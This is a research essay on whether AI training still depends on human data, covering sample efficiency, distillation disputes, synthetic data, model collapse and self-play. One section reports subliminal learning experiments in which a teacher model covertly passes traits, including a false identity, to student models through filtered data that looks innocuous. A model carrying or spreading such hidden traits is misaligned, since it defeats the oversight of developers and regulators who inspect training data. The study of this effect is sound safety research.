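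They then compared how much compute each combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text collections cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied.

These are savings in compute, not data. Compute depends on both the size of the model and the number of tokens it is trained on, and Patel and Han chose the best size for each budget. If a developer gets a twelvefold compute saving by cutting both by the same factor, the model is trained on about 3.5 times fewer tokens. By the same calculation, the 3.7-fold compute saving from better recipes becomes a data saving of about 1.9-fold over six years.

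Even the 3.5 figure overstates how much less data developers need. UltraFineWeb was selected from a far larger web crawl, using a program trained to predict which text would improve a model. A model trained on that selection reads fewer tokens, but somebody still has to collect the full crawl. As with DCLM, the developer still depends on having the better dataset, so only the gain from better recipes clearly supports premise 1.

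Patel and Han acknowledge that their experiments were small. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, around 60,000 times fewer than Chinchilla. A small model can store only a little information from its training text, so careful selection helps it a lot. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, particularly if strict filtering would leave so little text that training had to repeat it dozens of times.

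The experiments probably undervalue better recipes as well. Many important changes to model design were made to keep very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which are not problems in small runs. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which may be why The Pile, which includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or demonstrations by paid experts, both of which have become more important since. The 12.0 and 3.7 figures are therefore decent evidence about small models in pretraining but weak evidence about the systems that AI companies now sell.

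A rougher estimate supports the same conclusion. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, looks at nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about one six-hundredth of the original cost. The post suggests that four factors could multiply to give this reduction: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering that uses the hardware more fully, and 8 from better data. These are guesses, and the writer disclaims any expertise in training models. Still, the post makes a useful case that core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the invention of the transformer.

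### Estimates of yearly progress

People often quote much faster rates of progress than these. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) reviews the published estimates and concludes that software progress in pretraining is severalfold a year. Patel and Han cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI of about threefold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, which is wide enough to be consistent with either slow or very fast progress.

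The estimate also covers more than sample efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts anything that lets a model reach the same capability with less computation, including better data. Ho has said better data may account for most of the progress. Some of it may come from a few algorithms that work better as training runs grow.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a far higher number by using a different measure. For each level of capability, it tracks how quickly the smallest amount of training compute needed by any model to reach that level has fallen. It estimates a fall by a factor of about 60 a year, using one choice of weights for the different levels. However, later models can learn from the outputs of earlier ones, and this kind of measure would leave out the compute used to train the earlier model.

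| Estimate | What became more efficient | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small-scale pretraining, better recipes only | 1.24 times |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer | About 1.3 times |
| Patel and Han | Small-scale pretraining, better text only | 1.51 times |
| Patel and Han | Small-scale pretraining, both together | 1.57 times |
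| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute, including better data | About 3 times |
| MIRI | Compute needed to catch up with a given capability | About 60 times |

None of these rates measures how much less data developers need each year, so the figure of 3 does not mean that they need a third as much annually. The rates for better recipes and core algorithms come closest to measuring this, and they are the lowest in the table.

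### The gap between models and people

People learn from far less data than any of these models. Patel puts the difference at close to a million times, but he rounds generously, and the same token counts could give a figure as low as 50,000. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's first 16 years of life count as training.

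One objection is that evolution did most of our training. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution could not have stored a trained brain in so little space, but it may have found a very good way of learning. This reply is reasonable, and it is encouraging for anyone hoping to improve sample efficiency, because it suggests that a much better learning method can have a short description.

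Another objection is that people also learn by seeing, hearing and touching. Patel accepts that counting this might bring the data from a childhood up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the gap to between 100 and 10,000 times. But people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent, so Patel doubts that the sensory data is what matters. I find this reply less convincing than the one about evolution.

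Blind and deaf people show that no single sense is essential, but they still have their other senses, so the senses together could contribute a great deal.

The limit that follows from the Chinchilla law rules out closing the gap with larger models of the current kind, as some people hope to do. oneill c, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts the figure but thinks it measures "the wrong loop" because it is about pretraining. A trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but Patel answers that trained models still need a lot of data for each further skill. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, while AI companies pay hundreds of experts to teach a model one type of work.

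Whichever figure is right, the gap is far larger than the 12.9 from Slowrun. Current models still need a lot of data, and there is a great deal of room for better methods.

### Could AI researchers find a better method?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI does the research that improves AI software. Each generation would speed up work on the next, so that many years of progress would fit into one year. Forethought expects that by the end of this period, AI will learn real-world tasks from as little data as people do, or less.

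The forecast assumes that AI can take over AI research. Forethought admits that a lack of data could delay this, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little that demonstrates good judgement about which experiments to run. The forecast also assumes that a very sample-efficient method exists and that AI can find it. Humans show that such learning is possible, but the method may be hard to discover or may run poorly on today's chips.

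A further assumption is that a method developed on computer tasks would work in the outside world. Forethought makes a good argument for this. The same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both chess and Go, even though a model trained to play chess cannot play Go. The transformer was likewise designed for text and is now used for images, sound and robot control.

The past record gives the forecast less support. Forethought says that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. But it accepts that much of the measured progress may have come from better data, and says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. If Patel and Han's results hold at larger scales, a forecast that extrapolates from past software progress is partly extrapolating from improvements in data. As one way around this, Patel and Han mention that automated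 researchers could also test and select data much faster than people can. That would speed up AI progress without making developers less dependent on data.

Forethought describes other obstacles that it thinks could slow progress but not stop it. Models would have no textbooks or years of online discussion to learn new techniques from, and data may become harder to improve once it is as good as the best human work. Forethought takes more seriously the possibility that progress depends on ever-larger training runs, which could prevent the acceleration altogether, though it classes this as a shortage of compute.

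Even if the forecast is right, AI companies would still need some data about each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. That is very little data by current standards, but much of it would belong to employers, many of whom now refuse to let AI companies train on their data. Forethought expects most to agree eventually, either for a high price or in return for a model that only they can use. But it says some may keep refusing because they distrust the AI company, their staff resist, or the law is an obstacle.

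## Training on another model's answers

A developer who cannot get an owner's data may still be able to query a model trained on that data or similar data. Training on that model's outputs is called distillation, and it is one of the two kinds of replacement in premise 2 of the erosion argument. If the outputs can replace the original data, the owner's refusal to share it matters less.

### How a student learns from a teacher

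A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose a training text reads "She drove to work in her car". Ordinary pretraining raises the probability of "car" after the first six words and lowers the probability of every other token. A teacher model might put 70% on "car", 12% on "truck", 5% on "van" and almost nothing on "soup". A student model that trains on those probabilities learns from one sentence that "truck" or "van" would also fit, which it would otherwise need many sentences to learn.

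Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compare learning from a teacher's full probabilities with learning from its written text. In one version of the first method, the student's loss at each position is

sum over all tokens v of T(v) × log( T(v) / S(v) )

where T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. The loss is zero when the two agree exactly. For one family of small models, the sum covers 50,304 tokens. With written text, the loss is only −log S(w), where w is the one token that the teacher happened to write. Over enough samples, both losses push the student toward the same probabilities, but written text gets there more slowly because each token is a single random draw.

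A student model can learn a lot from a small amount of text when it trains on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. In one experiment, the teacher supplied these probabilities for text the student had written. Training repeatedly on a few hundred distinct texts passed on about 90% as much of the teacher's preference for an animal as training on 20,000 texts did.

A model's owner can read all of its probabilities, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. A customer who sends questions to a company's model over the internet usually gets only the written answer, so most disputes over distillation are about written answers.

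### What an answer adds to the original text

A teacher model's answers cannot contain more information about the world than the teacher got from its training, but they can present that information in a form that is much easier for another model to learn from.

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) compared sources of training data by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on solutions to competition mathematics problems. Some solutions came from a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Others came from an ordinary chat model, or from former competitors whom the researchers had asked to write down their thinking in great detail. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

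| Who wrote the solutions | Number of solutions | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 50 | 19.3% |
| Ordinary chat model | 4,953 | 11.5% |
| People, first version | 50 | 5.5% |
| People, fourth version, edited by a chat model | 50 | 10.0% |

Training on just 20 of the reasoning model's solutions raised the score to 17.1%, above the 11.7% of a much larger model that specialises in mathematics. Du and colleagues suggest that people tend to solve a problem first and write it up afterwards, so a conclusion may come before the steps that led to it. The reasoning model's text keeps the steps in the order the model took them. The study covered only one group of volunteers and 50 problems, and Du and colleagues still hope that better human solutions would work. For now, though, people who sell worked solutions are competing with a model whose solutions are cheaper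 and more useful for training.

A second experiment tests whether the quality of the working matters when the answers are all correct. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on its own correct solutions, which raised its test score only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning the original model instead on correct solutions from a copy that had been through reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.2%, close to the copy's 74.8%. The copy was trained on 7,500 automatically marked questions, so its better solutions came from extra computing and not from new human text.

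Patel describes reinforcement learning in *The data black hole at the center of AI* as a way to use compute to find good data. A follower who trains on the resulting answers doesn't have to repeat the search. A former Alibaba engineer likewise told Reuters that a team can pay for one expensive answer and then reuse it many times (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

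Training on a teacher's reasoning can matter more than the size of the student model. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter student trained on a teacher's reasoning scored 55.4 on open-ended mathematics, beating a 14-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers.

### What a thousand examples can teach

In the best-known demonstration, *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

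The researchers tested the models on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition. The original model solved 8 and the fine-tuned one solved 15. The fine-tuned model solved 17 when the researchers made it continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. The Gemini teacher solved 18. A model trained on all 59,000 examples solved 16, no clear improvement on 15, while one trained on 1,000 examples picked at random solved only 11.

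The project relied on many more of the teacher model's answers than the 1,000 it trained on. Muennighoff and colleagues chose those examples partly by the length of the teacher's reasoning, so they needed all 59,000 answers first. Larger training sets also still had an advantage. A similarly sized model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples averaged 72.6% on the same competition, compared with 56.7% for s1.

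Muennighoff and colleagues guessed that the base model had already learned to reason during pretraining, and that the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that pretraining did not supply. Du and colleagues found some support for the weaker claim. The examples that worked on a model with 32 billion parameters did little or nothing for models with 7 billion and 14 billion, as one would expect if the smaller models had less reasoning ability to activate.

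Later work suggests that large-scale distillation does more than this. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. As the base model wrote, they nudged its internal activity toward one of a few behaviours, such as checking a result or going back a step, wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token. This recovered about 76% of the improvement in mathematics for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

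Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The 11% is weaker evidence than the 76%, because a failed reconstruction may only mean that the method missed something. Recovery was also higher, at 15% to 20%, for the two largest distilled models, which may have had more of the skills before distillation.

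Kim, Shrestha and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these findings. They distinguish accuracy, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from capability, which they measure by whether any of up to 256 attempts succeeds. When they distilled only answers to questions that the base model could already sometimes solve, accuracy rose but capability did not. DeepSeek's own distilled model, trained on 800,000 examples, improved on both. They attribute the gain in capability to new knowledge in the teacher's answers, although the two models also differed greatly in how much data they were trained on. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) also found that a model distilled from R1 solved problems that its base model could not.

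A few hundred or a few thousand answers from another model can therefore replace human demonstrations of how to use the knowledge and skills a model already has. Teaching it something new seems to take far more answers. Small sets are also narrow. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) notes that s1's 1,000 training examples covered mostly mathematics and code, and brought gains mainly in those areas.

Facts seem harder to pass on than ways of reasoning. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) added a teacher model's probabilities to training on ordinary text, between pretraining and post-training. Reasoning improved as the teacher's influence grew, but no setting beat training on text alone for factual recall. After post-training, the gap in recall narrowed or reversed when the teacher was large. If this holds more widely, a reference archive will keep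 its value to developers for longer than a collection of worked problems.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every output that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then chose cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

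The original explanation was that teacher and student must start from the same parameters. If they do, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves its parameters toward the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different parameters.

Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. They trained small models thousands of times. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any student in the comparison group did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models came from two different families, 14% of students did, typically by 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two larger models from different families.

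The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original parameters, and that it mostly disappeared if the instructions given to the model changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did see the effect without LoRA, in a very small model. More data may make it more robust. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers instructed a Qwen model to identify itself as GPT and removed every mention of the name from its outputs. After training on 100,000 of those outputs, a Gemma model, which is from a different family, ranked GPT first among possible identities.

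These experiments concern preferences and names, and they don't show that dangerous knowledge can be passed on through lists of numbers. They do weaken one kind of content lever, because someone who finds nothing objectionable in a student's training data cannot be sure that the student is free of the teacher's traits. A regulator would also have to know which teacher produced the data and how its developer trained it.

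### The dispute over Chinese developers

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to a memo reported by Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms. Google and xAI have made similar accusations, according to congressional testimony by Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute.

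In a joint advisory in September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of having extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it.

The accusers all accept that distillation is legitimate. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is over whose model is used as the teacher and on what terms. Fortune (2026) observed that the line between misuse and standard industry practice is blurred. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open-weight models.

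The Chinese government replied in private talks in Chengdu in July, where its officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the Reuters investigation in AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but does not tell companies to distil American models.

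Some developers train on another model's answers openly. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US ones. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and none offered a measurement.

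The published quantities suggest that distillation matters mostly after pretraining. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion or more that leading models train on, so a developer could not build a base model from them alone. But 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples used to train DeepSeek's distilled models. If even a small part of those exchanges went into training, they could have made a large difference to post-training.

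### Does distillation explain how laggards catch up?

Patel infers from how quickly followers catch up that data drives most progress, and that followers get that data by distillation. A company's customers can collect its model's answers, but they cannot see its training settings or the details of its design. If those hidden methods drove most progress, he argues, catching up would be harder than it is.

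The lag he refers to comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate of its was three months. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven months in October for cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

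Epoch AI's figures also show followers using much less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on the index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. A follower that learns from a leader's answers would be expected to save compute in this way, because the leader has already done the search.

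But other explanations fit the same facts. Methods also spread between developers, who publish many of them. Followers can buy demonstrations and practice tasks from the same kinds of supplier that Patel says the leaders use. If they do, that would support his view that data drives progress, but not his view that followers get that data by distillation. Better algorithms would also let any later model match an earlier one with less compute.

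The lag may also depend partly on how it is measured. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that foreign developers could use distillation to release products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks". If distilled models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work, the true lag is longer than benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models?* warns that the lag can also be overstated, because closed models often take more of the tests and one of them is therefore more likely to cross a threshold first by luck.

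Patel's inference is plausible, but the lag alone cannot establish it. A better test would be whether followers fall further behind when leading companies restrict access to their models, as they should if distillation matters as much as Patel thinks.

### The teacher as a point of control

The main objection to this half of premise 2 is that somebody has to train the teacher. Its developer needed trillions of tokens of original text and, in many fields, demonstrations by paid experts. The student also usually starts from a pretrained base model. Distillation lets later developers do without some of the data the first developer needed, but the industry as a whole still needs that data.

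Data-based levers therefore still work on the first developer, but have less effect on developers that train on its model's answers. A publisher can still charge the company that trains the teacher, but may get nothing from companies that train students on the teacher's answers. If filtering the training data keeps a teacher from learning how to make a dangerous virus, its answers cannot teach a student to do so. But a single capable teacher trained without the filter could pass that knowledge to every other developer's models.

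A student model also cannot easily surpass its teacher through distillation alone. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on R1's answers brought Nvidia's largest model close to R1 but not past it, and that going further required large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to lead still has to find or generate new data.

Access to the teacher model also becomes a lever. A leading closed model is a better point of control than a body of text, for the same reasons that compute is governable. Only a few companies run such models, and they can refuse a customer or limit the customer's queries. This moves power from the people who made the original data to the companies that trained on it.

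Terms of use are the weakest form of this control. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Breaking those terms is not a crime in itself, and an American company may find it hard to enforce a contract against a developer in China. Answers are also easy to share. Muennighoff and colleagues published all 1,000 of their examples, so anyone can train on the Gemini reasoning in them without dealing with Google. Provenance rules would need to address whether the original terms still bind such a user.

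Technical limits can do more, particularly against large-scale collection. Anthropic detected campaigns of millions of exchanges. A few thousand questions would be much harder to tell from ordinary use, and s1 needed only 59,000. Access limits are therefore better at stopping the large transfers that seem to teach new capabilities than the small transfers that activate existing capabilities. More sample-efficient distillation would require fewer answers, making the student model's developer harder to detect.

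Companies can also hide a model's reasoning and show only its final answers, which they can't hide because they sell them. The results of Du and colleagues and of *Scale or Reason?* suggest that hiding the reasoning would make the answers much less useful for training. It would also make them less useful to honest customers who want to check the working.

Open-weight models also limit what restricting access can achieve. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and Du and colleagues got their 20 examples from an open-weight reasoning model. If the leading companies closed off their models completely, followers could still learn from open-weight models, which are about four months behind on Epoch AI's general index. The restriction would gain more time than that only if the open-weight models themselves depend on distilling closed ones, and Washington and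 the Chinese developers disagree about whether they do.

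## Synthetic data and learning without human examples

Even with distillation, someone has to find the data to train the first teacher. If models or programs could produce that data too, publishers, experts and other data owners would lose influence over leading developers as well as followers. This is the other half of premise 2, and the strength of the evidence for it varies greatly with what the model has to learn.

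### Four ways to make training data

The simplest method is rephrasing. A model rewrites an existing document, for example turning a rambling forum post into an encyclopaedia article or a set of questions and answers. The student model is then trained on the same content in several forms, some clearer than the original. The developer still needs the original because it supplies the facts.

A model can also write new text from a prompt. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, took keywords from web pages and had a model write textbook chapters about them, with explanations, examples and exercises. The facts in such chapters come from what the model retained from its training text, so the chapters still depend indirectly on human input.

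Reinforcement learning replaces human solutions with the model's own successful attempts. A verifier, such as a program that runs code against a set of tests, decides which attempts succeed. People usually still supply the problems and the verifier. The model must also already succeed occasionally. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will need about 100 attempts to find a solution, while one that solves it once in a million attempts has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in 1,000.

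The verifier also has to be accurate. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts and 100 of them are right. A verifier that passes 1% of the wrong answers lets through 99, so about half the resulting training data is wrong. A program that checks formal proofs almost never makes this mistake, whereas a person or a model grading essays often does.

In self-play and related methods, models produce the tasks as well. A model may play a game against a copy of itself or set problems for another model. People supply only the rules and a way to score the result. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* that other researchers have applied self-play to formal mathematics, reasoning, coding and software tool use, but have nearly always started from a model pretrained on human text.

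### Synthetic text compared with human text

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. But with a large data budget, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%, while the best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% in the smaller experiments and grew with scale.

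The web text in this study was unfiltered, so good filtering would probably have produced some of the same benefit as rewriting. The rephrased third also came from human documents. Still, the method takes little compute. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better and was sometimes worse. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated more than a trillion tokens and found no benefit from models above 1 billion parameters. Developers therefore don't need a leading model to rephrase text.

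Rephrasing can still help a developer who already makes good use of repeated text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, having already tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay. Adding 32 rephrased versions of each document lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, a data multiplier of 1.48. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the multiplier to 1.64. The best method inserted passages into each document that explained how the later parts followed from the earlier ones, and it reached a multiplier of 1.80.

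These gains are small compared with the 5.17 that the same group estimated for ensembles, although the two approaches work together. The rephrasing model was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so part of the gain may be distillation. Kim and colleagues doubt that distillation explains all of the gain, because a student five times larger, and so closer in ability to the rephrasing model, gained more from the synthetic text.

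Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided the problem by not using an outside model to write the text. They pretrained a model on a fixed collection of documents, found pairs of related ones, and trained the model to write the second document of each pair from the first. They then used it to write billions of tokens of new documents from the old ones, and trained a fresh model on the old and new documents together.

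In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 200 billion tokens but had only 10 billion tokens of human text. Repeating that text 20 times gave an average score of 47.7% on six question-answering benchmarks. Using synthetic text for 75 billion of the 200 billion tokens raised the score by 2.3 percentage points, while using 200 billion tokens of human text without repetition raised it by 5.5. The synthetic text therefore gave 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much human text. In a larger run, with 50 billion tokens of human text and a trillion training tokens, synthetic text gave 48% of the benefit of having about ten times as much human text.

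The new documents were less reliable about facts. In one original, a reviewer of San Diego coffeehouses complained that the staff of Café Lestat could not make excellent espresso. A synthetic document based on it called the café's baristas "amazing". Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller run and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. Despite these errors, a model can learn from such text how people write reviews.

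Synthetic text may also help large models less than small ones. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared paraphrasing with repetition in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They extended the Chinchilla law to count each paraphrased or repeated token as a fraction η of a fresh one:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (D + η × D′)^β

Here D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ is the number of paraphrased or repeated ones, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. As D′ grows, η shrinks, so ηD′ approaches a ceiling. The table gives that ceiling as a multiple of D, calculated from the fitted values for a model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

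| Model size | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 14 times the fresh text | 35 times |
| 600 million | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |

If the last row is right, paraphrasing is almost useless for models of the size companies sell. Yet *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23.2 billion tokens of its synthetic dataset matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an older web-based dataset. Qin and colleagues paraphrased documents the model was already training on and measured how well it predicted ordinary text from a carefully curated collection, whereas *BeyondWeb* used benchmark scores and a weaker comparison. Against another synthetic dataset, its data saving fell from 7.7-fold to 2.7-fold. The company behind it, DatologyAI, works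 in data curation. Paraphrasing thus seems good at improving mediocre text but much less good at making up for text a developer doesn't have.

Owners of small specialised archives may have more to fear from repetition. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed scarce text, such as 50 million tokens of German, with plenty of fresh English. The best results came from repeating the scarce text up to 15 or 20 times, far more than usually works when all the training text is repeated. A developer can therefore get a lot out of a small archive, but still has to obtain it once.

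### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models can deteriorate when each generation trains on the outputs of the one before. They called this model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that rare events disappear from the model's output and its behaviour narrows.

Chance alone can remove a rare topic from the training data when models learn from their predecessors' output. Suppose that one in every 100 human documents mentions a rare disease, and that each new model trains on 100 documents written by its predecessor. Suppose also that each model mentions the disease with a probability exactly equal to its frequency in the training data. The chance that none of the first 100 generated documents mentions the disease is 0.99^100, or 37%. If that happens, the next model cannot learn about the disease, and neither can any later model. The chance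 that mentions have disappeared rises to 53% after two generations and to more than 70% after five. Mentions can also become more common by chance, but such an increase can later reverse.

Keeping human data prevents this outcome. If every training set contains the original 100 human documents as well as 100 generated ones, at least one document in 200 will always mention the disease. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data replaces real data in every generation. It also finds that collapse is no longer unavoidable when as little as 1% real data is kept. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several studies in which adding synthetic data to the real data, instead of replacing it, reduced collapse.

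Researchers still disagree about whether mixing real and synthetic data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough, but also a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists in mixtures. According to *Context Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues found that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Kang and colleagues found no such damage from rephrased text, though their mixtures with textbook-style synthetic text did show some of the predicted decline. They tested only one generation, so their results provide little evidence about errors that build up over many generations.

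Some of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the model that Yang and colleagues trained on synthetic documents might count as collapsed, because training on 200 billion tokens of different human text would have produced a better model. But it beat the model trained only by repeating the same human text, so synthetic data was useful for a developer who cannot get more human text. Owners of additional human text still have reason to expect buyers, since their data would improve the model more than synthetic documents did.

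To keep human data in the training mix, developers also need to know which data came from humans. This becomes harder as model outputs spread across the web, so developers have their own reason to want provenance records.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Board games are the clearest case of human data becoming unnecessary. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random moves and, after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

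AlphaGo Zero's neural network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position and predicts who will win. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to search through possible continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the one the network rated most probable, so the network is trained to match the search results and to predict the actual winner. The improved network then makes later searches better. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within a day.

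This was possible because the rules of Go are fixed and completely known, so a program can generate as many genuine games as needed. The rules also determine the winner, so labeling each finished game correctly takes almost no effort. In principle, the rules determine the best move in every position, and as Cowsik and colleagues point out, a computer with unlimited power could find it by brute force. AlphaZero needed computing power to work out what followed from the rules, but no further information about the world. No such rules determine whether a patient will recover or a legal argument will persuade a judge.

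### Learning from sequences that another model makes

Cowsik and colleagues, including researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford, tried pretraining through self-play with no game to learn. Tel Aviv University announced the results in November 2026. Two small models start with random parameters. One, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language. A computer runs each program to produce a sequence of numbers, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and the other model, the learner, trains to predict the next number.

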